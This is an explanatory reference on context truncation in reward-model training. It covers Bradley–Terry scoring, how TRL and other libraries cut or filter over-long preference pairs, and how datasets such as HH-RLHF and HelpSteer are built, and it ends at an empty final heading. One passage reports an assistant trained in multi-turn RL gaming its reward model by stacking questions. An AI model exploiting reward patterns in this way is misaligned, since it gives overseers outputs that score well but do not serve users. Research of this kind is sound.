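# Context truncation and what reward models judge in multi-turn conversations

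## How a reward model scores a conversation

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score conversations. It takes a conversation ending in an assistant's reply and outputs a single number for quality. It learns from comparisons in which people, or sometimes another language model, have marked one reply as better than another. Developers then use its scores to train a second model, the assistant that users talk to. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

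Conversations with an assistant can run to dozens of messages, but the software that trains reward models accepts only a fixed amount of text per example. Context truncation means shortening a conversation to fit that limit. Most of the comparisons used for training also differ only in the last reply. It is therefore unclear how much of a long conversation affects the score. The score could depend on the early messages, the latest request, or little more than the opening lines of the reply.

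### Why an early turn can decide which reply is better

A turn is one message by the user or the assistant. In an example dialogue about a dinner party, the user mentions a tree-nut allergy in turn 1. Turns 2 to 6 deal with the seating and the main course and don't mention the allergy. In turn 7 the user asks for a recipe for French macarons. These seven turns are the context, and turn 8, the assistant's answer, is the final reply.

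Suppose turn 8 has two candidates. One is a classic macaron recipe, with exact weights, oven temperatures and tips on folding the batter. The other explains that macarons contain almond flour and offers nut-free meringue cookies instead. Someone who had read only turn 7 would probably pick the classic recipe, because the user asked for it, but anyone who had read turn 1 would have to pick the cookies. The two versions of the conversation form a preference pair, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", and in this case turn 1 alone determines which is which.

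The almond flour example comes from *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents. A model with the allergy in its context handled the request correctly. A separate memory system handled a more direct version of the request, but did not account for the allergy when the request was indirect.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) tests assistants on many conversations of this kind. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes. The paper's results on automated grading are more relevant to reward models. Language models that graded replies from the raw conversation agreed with human raters 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when the grader answered a yes/no question written for that case, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. With such a question, the grader doesn't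 have to find the early fact and connect it to the reply, so those steps probably account for much of the difficulty. However, the question also states the pass criterion, and the graders were models from 2024.

Newer assistants can still fail to use an earlier fact in their answers, even when it is in the context and they mention it in their reasoning. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examines three MultiChallenge items that depend on a fact from earlier in the conversation. Before the extra training that the study tests, the model mentioned the fact in its reasoning in 18 of 24 attempts, but all 24 failed.

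### One sequence, one score

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a reward model can score the macaron dialogue, software uses a chat template to flatten it into a single sequence of tokens. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that the template wraps each message in special markers. These show where the message starts and ends and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant, or the "system" role, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The finished sequence is the context, then the final reply, then an end token.

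The model converts each token into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the light of the text before it. In the left-to-right models on which developers usually build reward models, a hidden state can draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on everything. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives this reason for taking the score from the last token of a reply. A linear layer, which is just a weighted sum with learned weights, turns that hidden state into the score:

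$$r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

*CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, uses this formula. Its linear layer starts from random weights, and training adjusts both the layer and the language model underneath it. Software pads the shorter sequences in a batch with dummy tokens to make them all the same length, so the scoring code has to find the last token that is not padding. The model also produces outputs at every other position, but the standard recipe discards them in both training and use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

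This design does not fix how much turn 1 counts. The allergy affects the score only if the model has learned to carry that information through its layers to the final position. The model also computes the score at the last token, so if software cuts text off the end, the score comes from an earlier point in the conversation.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from preference pairs, the model needs a link between scores and preferences. The usual link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, and the formula becomes

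$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Say the nut-free cookies score 1.2 and the almond recipe 0.4. The strengths are 3.32 and 1.49, and the probability is 3.32 / 4.81, or about 0.69. Training minimises a loss, which here is the negative logarithm of that probability:

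$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For this pair the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the gradient that widens the score gap is one minus the probability, or 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so it is larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly.

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen conversation higher. Chance is 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the Bradley–Terry probability as the model's confidence and points out that a model can order a pair correctly with dangerously low confidence. Accuracy can therefore miss the effect of truncation. If removing turn 1 shrank the gap in the macaron pair from 0.8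 to 0.1, the probability would drop from 0.69 to about 0.52, but accuracy would not change.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 3 points to both leaves the probability at 0.69. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. When both conversations in a pair share their context, anything the context adds equally to both scores cancels out. The pair therefore gives the model no signal about whether the assistant did well in turns 2, 4 and 6. The context matters only if it changes how the two final replies compare, as the allergy does.

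A model can also do well on most pairs without learning this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if many of the better replies in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. Such a model could prefer the almond recipe because it is the more detailed of the two replies.

### What developers do with the scores

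In the standard pipeline described in the RLHF Book, developers first teach a language model to answer questions, then train a reward model on preferences. In the last step, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm also penalises drift from the starting model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

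The prompts in this step can be whole conversation histories from a dataset, with the assistant adding one reply to each. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also tries a multi-turn version, in which the assistant holds a full conversation with a simulated user. The reward model scores each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the assistant's reward is the average of these scores. The cancellation described above no longer protects against odd effects of the context, since the assistant has now written part of it. The reward model remained easy to game, even though it could in principle penalise repetition visible in the history, such as the assistant's habit of opening its replies with "Okay". The assistant exploited many of the same patterns as in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one reply.

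Best-of-N selection uses the scores without changing the assistant. The assistant writes N replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the top one. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* gives an example in which four replies score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-N picks the first.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model and trains the assistant on the preference pairs directly. The assistant's own probabilities supply the score:

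$$r = \beta \left[ \log \pi(\text{reply given context}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{reply given context}) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the first model may drift from the second. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens. Each token therefore adds its own term to a DPO score, whereas a linear layer produces one number at the end.

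### Early turns, early tokens and two kinds of bias

A generative judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess replies in words or digits. Many such judges compare two candidate replies and name the better one.

With judges in the picture, "early" and "position" can each mean two different things.

| Term | Meaning | In the macaron dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Early turn | A message near the start of the dialogue | Turn 1, which mentions the allergy |
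| Early token of the final reply | One of the first tokens of the last assistant turn | The opening words of turn 8 |
| Turn-position bias | Giving text more or less weight because of where in the dialogue it stands | The gap between the two scores changes if the user mentions the allergy in turn 5 instead of turn 1 |
| Order bias | Favouring a candidate because it comes first or second in a judge's input | A judge picks whichever recipe comes first |

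The final reply comes after all the context, so even its first tokens are late in the sequence. If the seven turns of context take up 900 tokens and the reply takes up 300, the reply starts at token 901 of 1,200. Evidence that the first few words of a reply largely determine its score is therefore not evidence about the effect of early turns.

Turn-position bias is hard to establish. If a user mentions an almond allergy in turn 1 and a reward model later scores an almond recipe higher than a safe one, the model may have missed the allergy because it came so early, or it may be bad at applying allergies wherever they appear. The only way to tell is to move the allergy to a different turn and keep everything else the same. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, reports that models lose track of inconspicuous constraints over many turns, but it tests models that write replies,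 and scoring replies is a different task.

Order bias is much better documented, usually under the name "position bias", which invites the confusion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as strongest when the candidates are close in quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, in both orders, and required them to choose one candidate. Swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the set-up. Earlier work mostly found that judges favoured the first candidate, but the three judges in *BayesJudge* (2026) favoured the second, one barely and another very strongly. None of this applies to a reward model that scores each conversation separately, because its input has no first or second candidate.

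### Why there is a maximum length

The maximum sequence length is the largest number of tokens that the software will pass to the model for one example, including the context, the final reply and the template's markers. The limit is largely there to reduce computation and memory use. In a standard language model, each token draws on every token before it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of these connections. Training also has to hold intermediate results in memory for both conversations of a pair. In addition, a language model can only handle inputs up to a certain length.

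A model's own context limit is often high. Hugging Face's *GptOss* page lists 131,000 tokens for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Long contexts require substantial hardware. To fit every prompt, *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn instructions, ran models with a 40,960-token limit on eight data-centre GPUs. Developers often train reward models with much lower limits. CRISP's limit is 2,048 tokens. The default in TRL, a popular open-source training library, is 1,024, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page, though users can raise it.

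Ordinary conversations quickly exceed that default. Those in MultiChallenge average about 1,230 words before the final reply, which is over 1,024 tokens even at one token per word. The macaron dialogue, with 900 tokens of context and 300 of reply, is 176 tokens too long. Whether the allergy reaches the reward model depends on how the software handles the excess tokens.

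## What training software does with conversations that are too long

Training software can shorten an over-long conversation at either end or leave it out. Keep-start truncation, which many libraries call right truncation, cuts the end of the sequence. Keep-end truncation, or left truncation, cuts the beginning. Filtering drops the whole preference pair. Some programs instead set separate length limits for the context and the reply, so that a long history can't cause the reply to be cut.

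### One preference pair with a limit of 1,024 tokens

Suppose a longer discussion of the seating brings the context of the macaron dialogue to 1,400 tokens. The chosen reply, with the nut-free cookies, has 300 tokens and the rejected almond recipe has 350, so the full sequences are 1,700 and 1,750 tokens long. The table shows what reaches the reward model if the limit is 1,024 tokens. The last column uses the same replies with the original 900-token context.

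| Treatment | Context of 1,400 tokens | Context of 900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-start | First 1,024 tokens of context, no reply | Whole context, first 124 tokens of each reply |
| Keep-end | Both replies; last 724 tokens of context for the chosen one, last 674 for the rejected one | The same |
| Filtering | Nothing | Nothing |
| Separate budgets, with priority for the replies | Both replies, first 674 tokens of context | The same |

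With the longer context, keep-start truncation removes both replies entirely. The two sequences now consist of the same 1,024 tokens, so the model gives them the same score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r - r) = -\log \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

The loss still pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a strength of 0.5. But both scores come from the same weights and the same tokens $x$, so the effects on the weights $\theta$ cancel:

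$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta r(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta r(x) = 0$$

The software doesn't crash, but the pair takes up space in the batch and the model learns nothing from it. If a quarter of the pairs in a dataset ended up like this, the average training loss could not fall below 0.17, and a developer might well blame noisy labels. In a test set, such a pair would be a tie, which pairwise accuracy counts as a miss. DPO gives the same loss for a different reason. Its score is a sum over the tokens of the reply, and no reply tokens are left.

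Keep-end truncation preserves both replies and the request for macarons, but it removes turn 1. The label still marks the cookies as better, although nothing in the remaining text explains why. The label made sense in the full conversation, but it is now misleading because the model learns from a comparison in which the preferred reply withholds the recipe the user asked for.

Keep-end truncation also leaves less history for the longer reply. Here the almond recipe gets 50 fewer tokens of history than the cookies. If the user repeated the allergy only in those 50 tokens, it would appear in the context for the cookies but not for the recipe, and the recipe would look harmless. Because the two sequences no longer share a context, the context's contribution to the two scores may no longer cancel.

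With 900 tokens of context, keep-start truncation does much better because it keeps the allergy, the request, and the first 124 tokens of each reply. That may be enough if the cookie reply opens by explaining that macarons contain almond flour. But if the decisive difference comes at token 200, the label depends on text the model never receives. The cut also removes the end token, so the model trains on replies that probably break off mid-sentence but will later score mostly finished ones.

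### TRL filters for reward models and truncates for DPO

TRL has separate programs, called "trainers", for reward models and DPO. Both have a default limit of 1,024 tokens, but they handle longer conversations differently. The reward trainer filters out pairs that are too long, as Hugging Face documented in April 2025 on its *Reward Modeling* page. A copy of the page from August 2026 specifies that the trainer removes a pair if even one of its sequences is over the limit. The DPO trainer truncates instead, and its current default is keep-start, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. So if a developer trains a reward model and a DPO model on the same data with the same limit, the reward trainer discards the 1,400-token macaron pair, while the DPO trainer keeps it without its replies.

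In version 0.9.4, the DPO trainer shortened the context first and cut the replies only if the sequence was still too long. The default was keep-end, and it still was in a release from before version 0.29, which had the 1,024-token limit. By version 1.10, Hugging Face had switched to keep-start and deprecated keep-end, which it plans to remove in version 2.0. It has also removed the separate limits for prompts and completions, so the limit now applies to the two combined. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* advises users to filter or shorten over-long prompts and completions before training.

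An unchanged DPO script can therefore produce different training data after an upgrade. The earlier keep-end default cut the mention of the allergy from the macaron pair, while the new default cuts the replies instead. A developer who compares a model trained before the change with one trained after it could easily attribute the difference to something else.

The public discussion of keep-end's future doesn't mention any experiments. In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (March 2026), the Hugging Face developer albertvillanova proposed always keeping the start, mainly to make the software simpler. Another developer, qgallouedec, looked at other training libraries and found that keep-end was rarely the default. qgallouedec wrote that checking papers as well would take much longer and probably lead to the same conclusion. That is a reasonable way to choose a software default, but the default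 is not evidence about which cut produces better models. qgallouedec thought that dropping over-long examples made more sense than truncating them. The two developers agreed that a "drop" mode would be useful, and albertvillanova closed the proposal.

Users get little warning when a cut removes something important from a text conversation, such as a mention of an allergy, because the missing text causes no error. Cutting tokens that represent part of an image, however, can cause an error during training, so Hugging Face recommends turning off the length limit for models that also take images.

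### The padding fault reported in TRL 0.16

Truncation can also go wrong when software performs steps in the wrong order. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer, a user of TRL 0.16.0, found that the DPO trainer padded all the sequences in a batch to the same length before keeping the last 1,024 positions of each. For a short sequence, those positions could be all padding.

The original macaron conversation has 900 tokens of context and a 300-token reply. If the longest sequence in its batch has 2,300 tokens, the software adds 1,100 dummy tokens to the end of the macaron sequence. It then keeps only positions 1,277 to 2,300, which are all dummy tokens because the real text ends at position 1,200. The same would happen to a 1,000-token conversation, even though it is within the limit.

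jdebaer noticed the problem because the logs contained "NaN" (not a number), the result of averaging over an empty set of tokens. The effect on training was less visible. With no reply tokens to add up, the log-probability of the reply came out as 0, and the trainer passed this 0 on to the loss. If the frozen reference model processed the same empty slice, the DPO score of the missing reply was also 0, whatever the reply had contained. The other reply in the pair could still have its full text. Training would then push that reply's score up or down against a constant, so this fault does more than waste a pair.

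A milder version would not show up in the logs. If the longest sequence in the batch had 1,900 tokens, the slice would start at position 877. It would keep the whole macaron reply but only the last 24 tokens of its context, whereas a correct keep-end cut would have kept 724. How much history a reply kept would depend on which other conversations were in the batch.

The report comes from a single user, who wasn't sure whether the problem was already known, and concerns one version of the DPO trainer. The reward trainer's filter doesn't involve this step. The current DPO documentation requires custom batching code to truncate before padding, which avoids the problem.

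### What other libraries do

The other libraries in qgallouedec's comparison mostly keep the start. Torchtune defaults to keep-start but offers keep-end as an option. Axolotl drops over-long DPO pairs. qgallouedec found no keep-end option in OpenRLHF, a widely used RLHF library, but found that it overwrites the last remaining token with an end token after a cut. The score then comes from an end token, as it should. With the 900-token macaron context, however, the model gets only 123 tokens of each reply before the end token, so both replies look as though the assistant stopped mid-sentence. With the 1,400-token context, the end token doesn't help because the two sequences are still identical.

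Limits can also differ between stages of training. In the example commands in OpenRLHF's documentation, the reward model trains with a limit of 8,192 tokens, while the reinforcement learning stage allows 1,024 tokens for the prompt and 1,024 for the new reply. A developer who copied both would train a reward model on long conversations and then use it only on much shorter ones. verl, another reinforcement learning library, limits prompts to 1,024 tokens and filters out longer ones by default. Under such settings, the assistant is not trained on long histories, even if the reward model handles them well.

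LlamaFactory, a popular library for fine-tuning language models, uses separate budgets. Its code for preference pairs carries a comment explaining that the response is more important, and *test_pairwise.py*, a test of that code, runs it in the reward-model setting. The length rule in LlamaFactory (2025) compares the context and the longer of the two replies with the limit:

1. If the longer reply takes up less than half the limit, the software keeps both replies whole and shortens the context.
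2. Otherwise, if the context takes up less than half the limit, the software keeps the context and shortens the replies.
3. If neither is that short, it divides the space in proportion to their lengths.

LlamaFactory's *test_processor.py* (2024) checks that, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, a 3,000-token context is cut to 600 tokens and a 2,000-token reply to 400.

In the macaron pair, the longer reply has 350 tokens, well under half of the 1,024-token limit, so both replies are kept whole and the context gets the remaining 674 tokens. The context is also the same for both replies, which keep-end truncation doesn't guarantee. But LlamaFactory's code for preference pairs cuts each part at its end, so the context loses its latest text first. The model receives the allergy and some of the seating discussion, followed directly by a reply about cookies or macarons, without the user's request. This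 might do little harm here, because the allergy is enough to decide which reply is better, but for most requests the latest message is probably what a reply most needs to answer.

Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, documents a more elaborate scheme for ordinary fine-tuning data. The software first shortens the user's messages, from whichever end the developer chooses. If that isn't enough, it shortens the assistant's messages from the end, and if the sequence is still too long, it skips the example. This order would work badly for the macaron dialogue, since the allergy and the request are both in user messages. However, developers can also set a maximum length for each turn, which shortens long messages but leaves short ones intact, including a one-line mention of an allergy. Reward model training could use the same method. Cerebras's code for DPO data uses a simpler split, by default limiting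 the prompt to 512 tokens out of a total of 2,048.

EasyDeL, a smaller training library, takes the same two approaches that TRL did before its default changed. Its DPO settings default to keep-end, and its reward trainer drops a pair if either sequence is too long.

### What filtering does to the dataset

Every pair that passes a filter is complete, with its full context and both replies. This is a real advantage over truncation, which can leave a label without the text that justified it. The drawback is selection bias. The surviving pairs are not a random sample of the original ones, because the filter keeps a pair only if

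$$\text{context length} + \text{length of the longer reply} \leq \text{limit}$$

Long conversations are the most likely to be removed, and a reward model could learn from them to use a fact from many turns earlier. The rule also makes the permitted length of a reply depend on the length of the context. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a reply can have up to 924 tokens after a 100-token context, but only 124 after a 900-token context. The filtered data would therefore contain no detailed answers late in a long conversation, even if the original dataset had plenty of them. A reward model trained on the filtered data would have to extrapolate to score such answers.

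Filtering is also more likely to remove pairs whose replies differ greatly in length. Suppose a context has 700 tokens and the replies have 250 and 400. The first sequence has 950 tokens and fits, but the second has 1,100 and doesn't, so the software drops both. It would have kept two replies of 320 tokens each, although the total amount of text is almost the same. This could affect length bias, because pairs with a large gap in length help teach a model when a longer answer is worse.

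The share of examples that a length limit removes depends on the data. According to a comment in the code of PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, a limit of 550 tokens removes only about 0.1% of examples, but these are individual prompts with their answers and are evidently short. If the data were conversations as long as those in MultiChallenge, a limit of 1,024 tokens would probably remove most of them.

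EasyDeL's reward trainer applies the same filter to the evaluation data, so the accuracy it reports covers only pairs that fit within the length limit. A model could score 90% on those pairs and do no better than chance on longer conversations.

### Settings in research, and an experiment that seems to be missing

Researchers also handle long conversations differently. MUSIC, a method for training on comparisons that span several turns, drops conversations of more than 2,048 tokens. Poolwise, a study that varies the context of a fixed reply, truncates on the right at 4,096 tokens. The 1,400-token macaron pair fits within both limits. If its context were 5,000 tokens long, MUSIC would drop the pair, and Poolwise would cut off both replies, leaving two identical sequences. Reports on reward models therefore need to give both the limit and the treatment, since "a maximum length of 4,096" could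 mean that long conversations were dropped or that they were kept without their replies.

Knowing both settings is not enough to work out how much truncation changes a trained model's scores. A reward model that received turn 1 in every training example might still have learned to ignore it. A model trained only on short conversations might handle long ones, because the language model it was built from has already learned to process long text. The effect is certain only in extreme cases, such as the pair with no replies left, from which the model cannot learn anything.

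Researchers could compare these treatments directly by training the same base model on the same preference pairs, once with each treatment and once with no cut, and testing the resulting reward models on long, uncut conversations. They would need to match the number of usable pairs across runs, since filtering and keep-start truncation both leave fewer comparisons to learn from. No published study appears to have done this for reward models.

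Developers can check how much of their data a given limit affects with a Hugging Face tool that plots the distribution of sequence lengths in a dataset. For a reward model, plotting the length of the context separately would also help, because keep-start truncation makes a pair useless if its shared context alone fills the limit.

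## How preference datasets are built and where their conversations differ

Even when a whole conversation fits within the length limit, a reward model can learn to use the early turns only if some of the labels depend on them. Most public preference data consist of final-turn pairs, which share a context and differ only in the final reply. Whole-conversation pairs, which differ over several turns, are much rarer. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the fact that comparing two long conversations takes a labeller far more time than comparing two replies.

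### HH-RLHF compares replies at every turn

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") comes from live conversations. Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful reply and the conversation continued from there. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which is treated as the worse one in training.

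A conversation typically yields about four comparisons. In the macaron dialogue, the worker would compare two versions of turn 2, then of turns 4, 6 and 8. Each comparison is a final-turn pair. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, likewise describes the samples as a prompt with two responses. With four comparisons per conversation, about a quarter of the pairs have a single user message as context and the rest are multi-turn. This is only an estimate, because Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker's preference was very weak.

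The procedure also affects the conversation histories, which contain the replies that won earlier comparisons in the helpfulness data and the replies that lost them in the red-teaming data. If a worker caught a mistake in turn 4 of a helpfulness conversation, the history for the turn 8 pair would usually not include that mistake.

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers more often collect a preference only for the last prompt. Splitting one conversation into several training examples can bias the data if done carelessly. For instance, turn 1 of the macaron dialogue would appear in all four contexts, and long conversations would contribute more pairs than short ones.

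### HelpSteer compares the last reply in someone else's conversation

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, different people write the messages and judge the replies. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its user messages from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. About 29% of the samples are multi-turn, and the average context has 2.8 turns. If the other 71% have one turn each, the multi-turn contexts average about seven, as many as in the macaron dialogue.

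Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two replies to each prompt for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. During the project, the researchers clarified with their vendor whether coherence should take previous turns into account. For licensing reasons, they also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from an NVIDIA model but kept the users' follow-up messages. A follow-up like "make the second one shorter" might then refer to a list that is no longer in the conversation.

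*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) added direct comparisons, in which annotators said which reply was better and by how much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) is larger, with 40,476 samples. It includes multi-turn contexts of up to 2,000 words, but annotators gave a preference only on the last assistant turn. The average context has 2,638 characters, compared with 711 in HelpSteer2, and the average reply has 1,695. At four characters per token, an average context and reply total about 1,080 tokens, which would exceed TRL's default limit of 1,024.

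Both preference datasets use three to five annotators per sample and keep the three scores that agree most. They drop the sample if those three differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also mislabel or drop pairs that depend on an easily missed early fact. Suppose four of five annotators overlook the nut allergy and prefer the almond recipe by two points, while the fifth notices it and strongly prefers the cookies. The filter discards the fifth score as an outlier, and the almond recipe becomes the chosen reply. If there were only three annotators and two noticed the allergy, the scores would differ too much and the pair would be dropped.

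In HH-RLHF, the person choosing between the replies is the one who mentioned the allergy, so they are less likely to forget it. But Lambert mentions a concern that people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward flattery.

### Skywork and UltraFeedback are almost entirely single-turn

Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K is a mixture of seven public datasets that many developers have used to train reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) lists 81,973 pairs. In six of the seven parts, the average conversation has two turns, one from the user and one from the assistant. The exception is HelpSteer2, which contributes 7,221 pairs. If 29% of those are multi-turn, the whole mixture contains about 2,100 multi-turn pairs, or 2.6%.

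Prompts in the Skywork mixture average 96 tokens and replies 527, so replies make up most of the training text. People labelled only a small part of the mixture. For nearly three quarters of the pairs, the labels come from the scores of ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, so a model trained on them partly learns to imitate ArmoRM. The company behind Skywork has since built a far larger mixture, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes as 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated.

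*UltraFeedback* (2023) contains 63,967 instructions, each with four replies and no conversation history. GPT-4 received each instruction with all four replies and scored every reply for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can turn these scores into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated reply with a random lower-rated one.

### Arena votes and InterMT cover whole conversations

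On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor may then continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024. A vote after the first answer gives a single-turn pair. If the visitor continues, each model's answers become part of its own history, and a single vote covers the whole exchange, so we can't tell from the vote whether the visitor was judging the last answer or still reacting to the first.

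InterMT, a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, has separate labels for individual turns and whole conversations. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025, *INTERMT*) used AI agents to expand each of 15,604 opening questions into a tree, with several possible answers and follow-up questions at each step. Crowdworkers first judged individual turns on four criteria, such as coherence with the context, and then whole conversations on five, such as whether the assistant recognised the crucial steps.

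| Dataset | Multi-turn content | Where the two versions diverge | What the labeller judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About three quarters of pairs (estimate) | Final reply | Which reply is more helpful, or more harmful |
| UltraFeedback | None | The only reply | GPT-4 scored each reply on four aspects |
| HelpSteer2 | About 29% of samples | Final reply | Five qualities of each reply, later also a preference |
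| Skywork 80K | About 2.6% of pairs (estimate) | Final reply | Varies, mostly scores from a reward model |
| HelpSteer3 | Average context of 3.5 turns | Final reply | Which final reply is better, and by how much |
| Chatbot Arena | Depends on the visitor | First reply onwards | Which model is better |
| InterMT | 42% of dialogues have five or more turns | Any turn | Each turn, then the whole conversation |

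### What a final-turn pair can teach

The first part of this reference explained that anything the context adds equally to both scores cancels out. To see what remains, write $x$ for the context and $y$ for the final reply, and split the score into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x,y)$$

Here $a(x)$ depends only on the context, for example on how well the conversation has gone so far. $b(y)$ depends only on the reply, for example on how detailed or polite it is, and $m(x,y)$ measures how well the reply fits the context. A real reward model doesn't compute these parts separately, and there is more than one way to divide a score among them. One way is to base $a$ on the context's average score over many replies and $b$ on the reply's average score over many contexts, and let $m$ be the remainder.

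For a final-turn pair with chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \big[b(y_c) - b(y_r)\big] + \big[m(x,y_c) - m(x,y_r)\big]$$

The earlier scores for the macaron pair were 1.2 for the cookies and 0.4 for the almond recipe. Suppose the context contributes 0.5 to each. The recipe is more detailed, so its $b$ is 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the cookies. But it is dangerous for this user, so its $m$ is −1.0, compared with 0.5 for the cookies. The cookies score 0.7 lower on $b$ but 1.5 higher on $m$, so they lead by 0.8 overall.

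Because $a(x)$ cancels, a reply that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 2 on another, as Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested what a model gains from learning $a(x)$ anyway. They trained small reward models on rated replies, with and without a loss term for each prompt's average rating. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked replies to the same prompt slightly better without the term, with 76.1% pairwise accuracy against 75.3%. But when they kept the top-scoring 30% of replies across all prompts, the replies selected by the model trained without the term had an average rating 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Information about the context can therefore be useful even though pairwise accuracy doesn't measure it.

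Suppose the assistant suggested walnut pesto for the main course in turn 4 of both versions, despite the allergy. Any penalty for the suggestion belongs to $a(x)$ and disappears from the loss. Training can still reward a final reply that corrects the suggestion, because the correction is part of $m$. In HH-RLHF, the worker would also have compared two versions of turn 4, so the reply suggesting pesto could lose there. But that worker could judge only what was visible at the time. If the assistant forgot to ask about the guests' budget in turn 2 and this caused trouble only in turn 7, there might be no pair that penalises the omission.

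Final-turn pairs can teach $m$, but the training signal for it is weak if $b$ already ranks most of them correctly. Suppose the more detailed reply is the better one in 95 of 100 pairs. A model that scores replies only on detail minimizes its average loss by scoring the more detailed reply $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ points higher. That loss is about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both replies the same score. Learning from context why the other five pairs are exceptions could lower the loss by at most another 0.20. The reasons may also have little in common, with one pair depending on an allergy and another on a budget.

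Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. In data that noisy, a reward model that hasn't learned to use the context can't distinguish the exceptional pairs, where the better response depends on the first turn, from pairs the worker mislabelled.

Some pairs do force the model to consider the request. In WildGuardMix, one of the sources in the Skywork mixture, a refusal is the better reply to a harmful prompt and the worse reply to a harmless one, so no fixed preference for or against refusals can rank both kinds correctly. Bai and colleagues found a similar conflict in their data. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa, while models trained on both learned to handle both. However, a model can often infer the request from the reply alone, as when the reply explains how to rob a bank.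 The WildGuardMix pairs are also single-turn, so at most they teach a model to read the latest message.

Bai and colleagues also broke down accuracy by turn. It was somewhat higher for the first exchange and nearly constant after that. The model may have used the growing history well or mostly ignored it, and distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that remove the history.

### Whole-conversation pairs have one label for several turns

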